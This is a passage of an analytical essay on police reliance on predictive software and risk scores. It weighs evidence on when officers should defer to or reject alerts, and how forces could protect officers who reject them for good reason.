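Severity cannot be the whole explanation, even though a missed killing is worse than a missed burglary. In the second half of the Philadelphia experiment, the software forecast shootings, robberies, serious assaults and killings, and officers still complained about it. The two officers who discussed the killing one block outside their square used it to mock the software. They did not seem to think anyone would blame them for it.

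It is much easier to connect a crime with an earlier decision when the alert names a person rather than a place, because an investigator can look up the name. If someone is shot on a flagged street, there may be nothing to connect the shooting with a patrol car that left an hour earlier. The forecast covers many people in a map square for one shift, and the car cannot be everywhere in that square.

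The investigator also needs a record of the decision and an identifiable person who made it. Each person has less to fear when more people might have made the decision. The English chief inspector could expect to face questions because choosing whom to deal with was part of the job. In the Netherlands, responsibility for a missed street could fall on the software's developer, the analyst who changed the forecast or the officer who drove past.

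If these explanations are right, officers should fear blame most when the software warns of a killing, identifies the victim or the attacker, and records which officer dismissed the warning. VioGén comes closest to meeting these conditions, but its officers can't openly reject a high score because they aren't allowed to lower the risk level.

The comparison is also weak because officers use forecasts about places differently from scores about people. A patrol officer can see that a street is quiet but can't see whether a man will be violent next year, so officers may defer to scores about people simply because they have less evidence to set against them. Researchers also spoke to different kinds of staff. The fear comes mainly from a chief inspector who used the software enthusiastically, and most of the resentment comes from patrol officers who had not asked for it. Senior officers may worry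 more about inquiries whatever the software predicts.

A police force could test the explanations by introducing two versions of its software. In half of the districts, the software would record who dismissed each alert, and in the other half it would record only that someone had. Both halves would receive alerts about people and about places. If officers in the first group accepted more weak alerts about named people than the second, but no more weak alerts about burglary, that would be good evidence that they feared being traced after a serious crime. If they accepted more of both, the log itself probably bothered them. If the two groups behaved alike, the chief inspector's fear might be real but have little effect on what police do.

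## When does deferring to the system do harm, and when does it help?

If operators' doubts about alerts are mostly mistaken, fear of acting on them could protect the public. Babuta and Oswald cite reviews going back to the 1950s in which statistical forecasts were more accurate than unaided human judgement in a range of fields, including predicting who will reoffend, although only under controlled conditions. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2024), which combines 31 studies and 45,673 judgements of risk, also found that formal tools predicted violence better than judgements made without them. An officer who decides that a flagged man is harmless after glancing at his name is making this kind of judgement.

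An operator who doubts an alert but sends a car because she fears blame may be doing the right thing for a bad reason. That depends on whether the software predicts better than she does, and on what happens to people when the software is wrong.

### Bail judges who overruled an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measures how well judges do when they overrule software. It covers 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States. Software scored each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6 and recommended detaining those who scored 6. The judges overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

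A lenient judge releases more risky people than a strict one, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge freed 80% of defendants, they asked how the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have behaved. They could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. But chance largely determined which judge heard a case, and some judges released nearly everyone. The researchers used the differences between judges to estimate how often defendants with any given score would have missed court or faced a new arrest.

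They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The 69% figure is rough, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. On average, the judges' decisions raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, although they overruled it about as often as their colleagues. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. This gives little support to police who want to rely on their instincts, though with so few judges it could be partly chance.

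These results do not show that fear of blame would help. Fear of blame makes operators accept more alerts, but the researchers held the release rate fixed, so they tested whether judges chose the right people to jail, not whether they should jail more. Angelova and colleagues found little change in misconduct when judges facing re-election followed more recommendations to detain. The weaker judges in the larger study also jailed more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for serious violence while on bail, again with no detectable change in misconduct.

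The judges had a written report on each defendant with information the software ignored, including detailed charges and warnings such as evidence of mental illness. The researchers found signs that the better judges used this information to improve their decisions. But judges usually decided from the report before the hearing, which rarely lasted five minutes, so they had little chance to learn more.

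### Child-welfare screeners who noticed a fault

Screeners at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had much more information. They decide which reports of abuse or neglect need an investigation, and they have both the call and the family's records. In August 2016, the county gave them software that scored each case from 1 to 20. If a child scored 18 or more for the risk of removal from home, the software marked the case "mandatory", and the screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

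A fault then caused the software to read some records as zeros and display the wrong score in some cases. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. The screeners investigated 66% of all cases marked mandatory, but only 57% of those that the software had marked mandatory by mistake.

The screeners were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Their concern was justified, as social workers then offered services to more than half of the underestimated families investigated, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

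The screeners showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high, except among the highest scores. This is a concern for policing, where inflated scores send officers to the wrong people. More than half of the mistaken "mandatory" labels still led to an investigation, although some of those families may have needed one anyway.

De-Arteaga and colleagues judged the screeners mainly against the software's own corrected scores, so their study shows that people can catch data errors, but not that they predict better than properly working software. The screeners could open the records that the software had misread, and they had learned the job before the software was introduced. Recruits who have always worked with a score might be less likely to check the records.

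### What an average gain can hide

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 alerts, 950 are ordinary and 50 are unusual because the data are faulty or the operator knows an important recent fact. In the ordinary cases, the system is right 80% of the time and the operator 70%. In the unusual ones, the system is right 20% of the time and the operator 80%.

| Who decides | Right in 950 ordinary cases | Right in 50 unusual cases | Total right |
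|---|---|---|---|
| **Always the system** | 760 | 10 | 770 |
| **Always the operator** | 665 | 40 | 705 |
| **The operator in unusual cases only** | 760 | 40 | 800 |

A force that looked only at the totals would tell staff to always follow the system. Staff would then make 65 more correct decisions overall, but their mistakes in unusual cases would rise from 10 to 40. The instruction would do more harm than good if a mistake in an unusual case were more than about three times as harmful as one in an ordinary case.

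The best arrangement requires operators to recognise unusual cases. An operator who thinks every case is special will end up in the second row, as most of the bail judges seem to have done. A rule that everyone must defer would also prevent the few who beat the algorithm from overriding it. The researchers could not reliably identify these people individually, so a police force would struggle to exempt them.

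Sometimes a whole model is faulty. Bristol's model for finding children at risk of sexual exploitation originally used both council and police records. When the police wanted to score children across five council areas, they failed to agree on data sharing with the other councils, so they rebuilt the model using only their own data. According to Wilding and Burgess, Bristol staff noticed that vulnerable children had disappeared from the results. One staff member complained that people who had been victims of sexual offences in the past month scored below people who had committed burglaries.

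The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* (2026) reports that children at risk could have "slipped through the net". Staff doubts helped expose the problem. If managers had trusted the list more than the staff who used it, the council might have taken longer to abandon the model.

### Are police tools accurate enough?

A tool can beat an officer's guess and still predict poorly. Ryland, Burghart and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 studies of 28 tools, covering 256,125 people, in *Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage*. They measured accuracy as the chance that a tool scores a random person who goes on to have the predicted outcome higher than a random person who does not. On this measure, 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The averages for different outcomes ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, with partner violence the lowest.

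The imaginary force with 1,070 alerts has a far better tool, which would score about 0.93 if its scores followed standard bell curves. A tool with a score of 0.64 that flagged the same number of people would catch about 23 of the 100 future offenders instead of 80, and its precision would be about 2% instead of 7.5%. Repeat partner violence is much more common than one case in 100, so real precision would be higher. Ryland and colleagues could not establish how much higher because the studies reported false alarms poorly, but they found that some newer tools performed well.

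Forecasts of where crime will happen can be much less precise. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined 23,631 forecasts that Geolitica (formerly PredPol) made for Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018. Fewer than 100 of them, or less than 0.5%, matched a crime of the predicted type later reported in that place during that shift. The success rate was 0.6% for robbery and serious assault and 0.1% for burglary.

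Plainfield's police said they had never used the forecasts to direct patrols, which makes this an unusually good test of the forecasts' accuracy. The journalists excluded the 129 forecasts whose locations officers had happened to visit, so patrols can't have prevented many of the crimes that were predicted but didn't occur. They also looked for crimes in an area slightly larger than each forecast square. *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), their account of the method, reports that the forecasts anticipated only 34 of the 336 reported crimes of the types the software was meant to predict.

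The test has limits, because many crimes go unreported and even a good forecaster will usually be wrong about a small square during a single shift. The Markup also did not test whether Plainfield's officers would have chosen better squares. In Elgin, Illinois, which also bought the software, the police chief wrote that many officers thought they could make similar predictions themselves. The company told her department that the software might not work well where there was little crime.

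The best recent figures for a tool in use come from Avon and Somerset Police. The force's general offender model had a precision of 75.5% in 2025, but it identified only 33.9% of the people who went on to offend. For every 100 people who went on to offend, it flagged 34 and missed 66, and it also flagged 11 people who did not offend. If these figures are right, an officer who rejects one of this model's alerts without a specific reason will usually be mistaken.

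The figures warrant caution. The force also lists a Matthews correlation coefficient for each model, a measure of accuracy that cannot exceed the square root of the product of precision and recall (the share of future offenders identified). For this model, the limit is about 0.51, but the force lists 0.71, so the numbers cannot all describe the same set of predictions. Two of its other models reportedly exceed 98% on both precision and recall, which would be extraordinary for predictions of human behaviour, possibly because the data used to make the predictions already included the outcomes being predicted. The force said it did not record true and false positives.

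Wilding and Burgess gave Eticas, an outside auditing organisation, the force's data on 13 models from 2017 to 2024. Eticas found that most had low precision and that some models' results changed sharply over time. The force says it never deployed some of the models and is now looking for an independent party to review them.

### What wrong acceptances cost

If Plainfield's officers had accepted every forecast, they would have had to make about 80 visits a day. Logged patrols averaged about 20 minutes, so these visits would have taken nearly 27 hours of police time a day, or more than 78 hours for each forecast that matched a crime. Even then, an officer who spent 20 minutes of an 11-hour shift in a square could easily have missed the crime.

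Needless police contact can also hurt people. The criminologist David Weisburd, who reviewed an early academic paper by two of Geolitica's founders, told The Markup, "If you send the police somewhere, bad things could happen there." Gizmodo's *How We Determined Predictive Policing Software Disproportionately Targeted Low-Income, Black, and Latino* (2021) cites a study that found that the more often police stopped young boys, the more delinquent behaviour the boys reported up to 18 months later. If the stops caused some of that behaviour, police who act on a mistaken prediction could help make it come true.

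These harms have to be weighed against the crime that police stops may prevent. Petersen, Weisburd and colleagues (2023), in *Police stops to reduce crime*, note that supporters credit stops with much of the fall in violence in major American cities. But when an officer accepts a mistaken alert, the burden of the stop falls on someone who was not going to offend.

Chicago's "heat list" scored residents on how likely they were to shoot someone or be shot. By 2016, more than 280,000 of them had scores high enough to attract police attention, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*. Most of these people cannot have been about to shoot anyone or be shot. Gizmodo reports that 85% of those with the highest scores were Black men, some of whom had no record of violence.

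In Pasco County, deputies made more than 12,500 checks on people the sheriff's office had flagged, at least one in ten of whom were children. People who suspect they are on such a list may find it hard to confirm. John Pegram, a police-accountability campaigner in Bristol, had to hire solicitors before Avon and Somerset Police would tell him he was in their app.

### How one alert can lead to the next

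Wrongly accepting an alert can also create records that make the next alert look more convincing. Suppose 100 offences a year occur on each of two streets, and residents normally report 40 of them.

1. By chance, police recorded 41 offences on the first street last year and 40 on the second. The software marks the first street.
2. A sergeant doubts that it is any worse than the second, but accepts the alert and sends a regular patrol.
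3. The patrol finds 20 offences that nobody would have reported, such as drug possession.
4. Police records now show 60 offences on the first street and 40 on the second, although the same number took place on both.
5. The software uses these records for its next forecast and marks the first street again. The sergeant now has less reason to doubt it, because the figures show 50% more crime there.

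If he had divided the patrol equally between the streets, police might have recorded 50 offences on each.

The loop weakens if the patrol deters crime. Suppose it prevents 30 of the 100 offences on the first street. Residents then report 28 of the remaining 70, and the patrol has to find more than 12 others for the street to have more recorded offences than its neighbour. The loop should also be weaker for burglary, which police mostly learn about from victims, than for drug offences, which they mostly find themselves.

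Gizmodo describes a 2016 study in which Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys suggest that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. The study shows how biased records can distort a forecast, but not that a real police force acted on such forecasts and fed the resulting arrests back into the data. PredPol's founders reported that in Los Angeles the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the areas. This offers some support for the software, but the analysts may have relied on equally skewed records.

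In the 11 police departments that gave Gizmodo arrest data, the arrest rate in a forecast area was the same whether or not the software had marked it that day. Officers may have ignored the forecasts. If so, the forecasts could not have changed police records much, but they could change them more if officers were pressured to accept alerts.

A similar loop can affect individuals. Pasco's points system counted arrests and appearances in crime reports, so a visit that led to either could raise a person's score and bring deputies back.

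### When agreement stops being evidence

An operator who is free to reject alerts gives her police force useful information when she accepts one. If she accepts 60% of right alerts and 20% of wrong ones, the odds that an alert is right are three times higher once she has accepted it. If fear of blame leads her to accept 95% of both, her acceptance gives no information about whether an alert is right. Her managers may still see the acceptance rate rise and conclude that staff trust the software because it works.

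The results of the visits may not correct them. A visit can prevent the predicted crime, which could make Avon and Somerset's precision figures too low, or it can uncover an unrelated crime, which could make the figures too high.

The best evidence for and against deference exists because people did not always defer. Angelova and colleagues could estimate how high-risk defendants would behave only because some judges released them against the software's advice. The Markup could check Plainfield's forecasts because officers had ignored almost all of them.

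### When is deference justified?

An operator should usually defer to the system if it has outperformed people like her in a fair test. In such a test, those people have the same information she has, and their results are compared with the system's at the same number of accepted alerts. A company's own accuracy figures cannot establish that its system outperforms them. The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation* (2025) tells British forces to retest AI tools after introducing them, and to consider using an independent evaluator for higher-risk tools.

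An alert must be likely enough to be right to justify the particular response. Outperforming the operator is not enough, because police can also leave people alone. Plainfield's burglary forecasts were right 0.1% of the time. Even if every visit to the right place had prevented the crime, following them would have been worthwhile only if missing a burglary was about 1,000 times as bad as making a pointless visit. If Avon and Somerset's figure of 75.5% is correct, it would easily justify offering help to someone the force's model flags, but not necessarily searching their home.

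How police act on an alert can matter as much as its precision. The R Street Institute contrasts secret watchlists with focused deterrence, in which police warn the people at highest risk directly and offer them social services and community support. A review of two dozen evaluations found that most such programmes clearly reduced violence. An offer of help is also less likely than a search to hurt someone the software flagged by mistake.

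An operator should not defer even to a good system if she knows something important that the system did not take into account. She needs access to the underlying records and enough time to read them, as the screeners in Allegheny County had. If she has no specific reason to think a case is unusual, she should be wary of overriding the system, because most of the bail judges did badly when they trusted their own judgement.

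Some of these conditions are easiest to meet for routine patrols, because a police force can test forecasts of common crimes on many streets. Killings are much harder to predict because they are rare. Yet fear of missing one may lead an operator to send armed officers in response to an alert that justified only a phone call.

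## What would protect an officer who rejects an alert for good reason?

Police in England and Wales already have official guidance that ought to protect an officer who rejects an alert for good reason. Their professional body, the College of Policing, set out ten principles in *Risk* (2013) for making and reviewing decisions under uncertainty, and rejecting an alert is such a decision. South Yorkshire Police's own policy, also called *Risk*, adopts the principles without exceptions.

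### Judging the decision by what the officer knew

Under the fourth principle, reviewers should judge a decision by how the officer made it, whatever happened afterwards. Under the sixth, they should ask whether a responsible body of officers of similar rank, specialism or experience would have made a similar decision in the same circumstances. Those officers need not be a majority. Reviewers also have to apply the standards of the time and consider workload, shifts and staffing. If the decision meets this test, the force should actively support the officer under the tenth principle, even if someone came to harm.

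In the model of the operator's incentives, this lowers R, the harm to her from a wrong rejection, provided she had good reasons. Suppose she expected R to be 2.7, and the principles convince her that it would be only 0.9 for a well-reasoned rejection. Her acceptance threshold would rise from 7% to 18%, more than halfway to the 25% that the public would want.

The College cites the Van Colle judgment to show that courts support reasonable risk-taking, but this may not convince an officer, who might take more notice of the detective's fine.

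Reviewers may also find the principles hard to follow, because telling people to ignore an outcome does not remove hindsight bias. A force could hide the outcome instead. It could take the file as it stood when the officer rejected the alert, mix it with files on rejections that were not followed by a crime, and give them all to ten officers of her rank from another force. If three of the ten would also have rejected the alert and can explain why, she has probably met the College's test. This takes up a lot of officers' time, so it is better suited to reviewing deaths than burglaries. After a notorious killing, someone on the panel might still recognise the case.

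The test also depends on how other officers behave. If fear of blame has led everyone in a force to send a car after every alert about a violent man, an officer who doesn't send one will seem unusual. The panel should therefore ask officers why they would send a car, as well as whether they would. An officer who says he would have sent one to avoid blame has given no evidence that the alert justified it.

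### Reasons for accepting as well as rejecting

The College advises officers to record their reasons when they depart from force policy. In its example, a force wants every speeding driver ticketed, and an officer who gives only a warning should write down why, in case he appears to have been improperly influenced. That makes sense for speeding, because the officer knows that the driver broke the limit. If a force applies the same rule to alerts, an officer who rejects one must justify doubting a prediction that may well be wrong, while a colleague who sends a car without reading the file doesn't have to write anything.

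A form that only rejections require makes deference cheaper by comparison. In the model, it cut the operator's threshold from 7% to about 3%. If she has to fill in an equally tiresome form for every acceptance too, the cost of the form, d, appears on both sides and cancels out:

pR + d > (1 − p)A + d, which simplifies to p > A ÷ (A + R).

Her threshold returns to 7% but rises no further, because the form doesn't reduce the blame she expects for a wrong rejection. However, an operator who must write down why she believes an alert has to look for a reason and may not find one.

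Requiring reasons for accepting alerts as well as rejecting them takes time. At two minutes per reason, a frightened operator who rejects 138 of 1,000 alerts would spend less than five hours explaining her rejections, but about 33 hours explaining all 1,000 decisions. The College accepts that officers cannot record everything, and suggests that forces concentrate on decisions where serious harm is likely or possible, such as those about domestic abuse and threats to life. A force could require reasons for accepting or rejecting those alerts but not for decisions about burglary maps, though staff might still paste the same sentence into every form.

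There is little evidence that written reasons protect officers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) notes that some agencies require written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides, and lists this among the safeguards researchers still need to evaluate.

### Checking accepted alerts at random

In the worked example, only 20% of wrong acceptances were discovered. If inspectors checked one accepted alert in ten and always recognised a wrong one, that share would rise to 28%, but the operator's threshold would rise only from 7% to 9%. If they checked half of all accepted alerts, the threshold would reach 18%.

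Inspectors often cannot tell when an officer was wrong to accept an alert, because the visit may have prevented the predicted crime. But they can judge whether she had good reason to accept it by checking whether she opened the file, whether it contained a fact that made the prediction much less likely, and whether the response fit the risk. An officer who sent a car to the home of a man who had been in hospital since Monday would have to explain her decision, even though nothing went wrong.

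The main support for random checks comes from laboratory work on accountability, in which people who had to justify their accuracy made fewer mistakes. Checking accepted and rejected alerts together also makes it harder for officers to guess which decision the inspector wants. If inspectors punish too readily, though, officers may become afraid to accept alerts or may stop opening them, so the sample should include unopened alerts.

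The College of Policing comes close to recommending such checks in its eighth principle, under which forces should regularly examine a selection of decisions, including ones that turned out well. In its more recent guidance, *Embed* (2025), the College concentrates on the technology, telling forces to test data-driven tools for false positives and false negatives and to have operators keep logs. A force could do all this without asking whether any officer had good reason to accept an alert. Green suggests that agencies track overrides, for example to look for racial disparities, but an agency that tracked only overrides would again be examining rejections but not acceptances.

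### What the operator sees, and when

A police force could have the operator record her own view before she sees the score. Green cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm if they made a preliminary decision first. Recording her view first may also protect her from blame, since mock jurors were less likely to fault a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's alert. In the model, this step could improve her ability to tell right alerts from wrong ones and lower R.

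An officer can most easily record her own view before seeing the score when the case reaches her for some other reason, such as a report of domestic violence. When the software has picked a man out of 300,000, she knows from seeing his file that he has a high score. The force could mix in files of unflagged people, but adding one for every flagged person would double the number she has to read. Her first view could also count against her if she wrote "high risk" and then sent nobody.

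She should also see how often alerts like this one are right. The College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* (2025) suggests reminding staff of a tool's limits, for instance with a disclaimer that its answers may not be fully reliable. Green's account of *State v. Loomis* shows why a general warning achieves little. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing if it came with a list of concerns about the tool. Judges received a score that the court had praised as reliable, along with a warning that it might be full of errors, and had no way to decide how far to trust it in a given case.

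A note that 15 of the last 200 people flagged in this way went on to offend would be much more useful. It would improve her estimate of p and give her evidence to cite after a wrong rejection, although disclosing error rates clearly helped the radiologist in only one of the two mock-juror cases. The note should give the number of past alerts as well as the percentage. Three correct alerts out of 40 is 7.5%, the same as 15 out of 200, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. A force can produce these figures only if it records whether each alert proved correct, which Avon and Somerset Police said it did not do.

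Explanations of how the software reached its score are less promising. Green reviews studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which people who could see how a model worked were worse at spotting its mistakes.

### A second reviewer

A colleague who looks at the same file may notice something the operator missed, and can share the blame if they are both wrong. The effect on the public depends on the rule for combining their opinions. The table shows the results for the 1,070 alerts if each of two operators independently accepts 60% of right alerts and 20% of wrong ones.

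| Who can send a patrol | Right alerts accepted, out of 80 | Wrong alerts accepted, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| **One operator alone** | 48 | 198 |
| **Either of two operators** | 67 | 356 |
| **Two operators, only if they agree** | 29 | 40 |

If either operator alone can send a patrol, they miss fewer offenders but cause many more needless visits. In practice, their decisions would overlap more than if they judged independently, because they read the same file and may share the same fears. The second operator should at least decide without knowing what the first one thought.

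A force may not have enough staff to review every alert twice. The Royal United Services Institute has called for a set procedure for cases in which an officer and an algorithm disagree. A good procedure would state who does the second review, how quickly, who makes the final decision and what happens in the meantime. It would also require a note of the conversation. The FBI had no such note after the Parkland shooting.

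If only rejections need a colleague's approval, as in Allegheny County's "mandatory" cases, the procedure adds a burden only to rejecting alerts, just as the one-sided form does. A force could avoid this by sending the most serious alerts to a second reviewer whether the first accepts or rejects them.

### Fewer alerts

A force can also raise the score at which the software produces an alert. Suppose the scores in the example with 10,000 people follow standard bell curves, and the force raises the cutoff until the system flags 2% of those who will not offend, instead of 10%. It will then flag about 53 future offenders and 198 other people. Alerts fall from 1,070 to about 251, and precision rises from 7.5% to 21%.

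The operator then has more time for each alert and fewer rejections she could later be blamed for. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, fewer recommendations are also better when overruling them carries a penalty. But 47 future offenders now go unflagged instead of 20. If one of them kills someone, no operator will have rejected a warning about him, and whoever chose the cutoff should answer for the missing alert.

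In *Scoping, risk and commissioning*, the College of Policing also asks forces thinking of buying a risk-assessment tool whether they would have enough staff to act on the greater number of assessments it would produce. A force without enough staff would leave its sergeants to choose which warnings to ignore.

### Who answers for the system?

Green doubts that better forms and screens can solve the problem. He studied 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, 20 of which restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. He argues that people are poor at catching an algorithm's mistakes, yet the promise that a person will check each decision reassures the public and can make faulty tools seem acceptable. An agency can also praise its software for being more accurate than people, then blame the person overseeing it when something goes wrong.

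His main police example is the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit. The police chief at the time had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time, but he blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said the detective and a commanding officer had since been disciplined. A force could similarly blame an officer who rejects a good alert.

Green would replace this reliance on individual operators with a process that has two stages:

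1. Before using an algorithm, the agency explains in writing why it is suitable for the decision and trustworthy enough for what is at stake. It also provides evidence that staff can oversee it, ideally from experiments first with members of the public and then with practitioners.
2. The public or an elected body reviews this report, and the agency may not use the algorithm until they approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar rule for surveillance technology, under which departments need the city council's approval.

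After a disaster, people would then have a reason to ask whether the agency should have adopted the system, as well as what the operator did with it. Green would go further and ban predictive policing.

Green's proposal would not necessarily help an officer who rejected an alert before a killing. If a council had publicly approved the software as trustworthy, she might find it even harder to explain why she doubted it. Green also cites substantial evidence that people tend to override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse, which is a reason to be careful about encouraging rejections.

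Adensamer and colleagues, who take the perspective of the staff who have to use these systems, warn of a "responsibility vacuum" in organisations that introduce software without settling who is responsible for what. With the Vienna Chamber of Labour, they developed guidelines for employers and works councils and a prototype program, Vera, that maps each person's responsibilities and highlights gaps and conflicts. A police force could draw up a simple map of this kind.

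| Question after a wrong rejection | Who should answer it |
|---|---|
| **Why did the force use this system?** | The chief constable |
| **Why did it produce so many false alarms?** | The senior officer in charge of the system |
| **Why did the operator have only five minutes?** | Whoever set staffing and workloads |
| **Why did she reject this alert?** | The operator |

Managers have to map who is responsible for each decision before anything goes wrong. If they do it after a death, they will be tempted to list only the last decision, the officer's rejection of the alert.

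British guidance now supports some of this. The College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* makes chief constables accountable for the technology they authorise, and tells forces to set the level of human oversight and quality assurance for each tool. The College's *Introduction* (2025) asks forces to name the people who authorise a tool and, where appropriate, the roles that act on its output. The Home Office's factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) also calls for clarity about who is accountable for an AI system's performance and who is accountable for the use of its output.

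But the guidance also leaves much of the responsibility with the officer. Under the College of Policing's *Data ethics principles* (2025), a person must make the final decision if it could affect individuals or communities. The *Appendix* to those principles includes a question about what safeguards ensure that "individuals retain ultimate accountability" for decisions based on data. Under *Ongoing monitoring*, officers should use their professional judgement about when to follow or depart from an AI's recommendation, but it does not explain how a force should treat an officer who departs from one reasonably and turns out to be wrong. An officer in that position has to rely on the 2013 risk principles.

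Some of Green's first stage is also in place. The College of Policing wants forces to test whether a tool works better than existing methods, and its *Deciding when to use AI* (2025) applies this to software that predicts which young people may become involved in knife crime. According to the Society of Evidence Based Policing's *Beyond Responsible AI*, a national checklist on whether such tools are valid is increasingly a condition of funding. Green's second stage is missing. Under the College's *Governance*, independent scrutiny is vital but only advisory, and the chief constable decides. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* reports that PoliceAI plans a public register of the tools forces use, with a first version due in autumn 2026. The register would let outsiders see which systems officers have to respond to, but would not give outsiders a vote on whether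 forces use those systems.

### Would protection shelter careless officers?

The College's test protects only reasonable rejections. Critics could object that a lazy or prejudiced officer would benefit as much as a conscientious one, but the test does not protect an officer who never opened the file. Nor does it protect one who does not regard violence between former partners as police business, because a responsible body of officers would not accept that as a reason.

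Investigating rejections only after a crime, as happens now, already protects careless officers. In the earlier example of 1,000 rejections, 100 were unreasonable, and the predicted event followed only 20 of those, so the other 80 would never be investigated. If inspectors also checked a random 200 of the 912 rejections that no event followed, they would probably find about 18 more unreasonable ones before anyone was hurt.

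A careless officer could still learn to write convincing reasons. An inspector can test some of them by ringing the colleague she claims to have consulted, or by checking the system's logs, which may show that she had the file open for only nine seconds. Others are harder to test. If she writes that she has known the family for ten years and is not worried, an inspector can confirm how long she has known them but not whether her judgement is sound.

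### A record that would stand up to review

Suppose software flags a man, Mr B, for serious violence, and the operator decides not to send anyone. Her record might look like this:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Alert** | Tuesday, 14:10. Mr B flagged for serious violence within two years. 15 of the last 200 such alerts were right. |
| **Checks** | Read his full file and the call log for his address. Rang the officer investigating the assault reported on 2 March. |
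| **Reason for doubt** | That assault raised his score, but the suspect is his brother, who has the same initials. No other violence on file since 2019. |
| **Possible harm** | An attack on his partner, which could be fatal. Unlikely, but I can't rule it out. |
| **Options** | Visit: would send officers to a family home over someone else's offence. Phone call: reached his partner alone at work. She described no threats and did not want a visit. |
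| **Decision** | No visit. Asked the data team to correct the file and score him again. |
| **Next step** | Sgt C to check the new score and call log on Friday. Send officers at once if anyone reports a threat. |
| **Completed** | Tuesday, 14:50. |

If Mr B attacks his partner on Thursday, her family may still think the police should have come. But a reviewer can check almost every line of the officer's entry and ask whether comparable officers would have done the same. If the entry had read "all talk, no further action", the reviewer could not tell whether the officer had looked at anything.

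Her reason is strong because it concerns a mistake in the score, so she is not counting again a fact the software had already taken into account. The phone call supports her reason but, under *Kurt*, could not replace her own assessment. When she completes the record also matters, because the College warns that a record completed after harm has occurred may look like an attempt to influence or even falsify the evidence.

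The exercise took her 40 minutes. Few alerts justify that much work. An operator who spent that long on each of the 1,070 alerts would need more than 700 hours, or about 167 hours for the 251 alerts at the higher cutoff.
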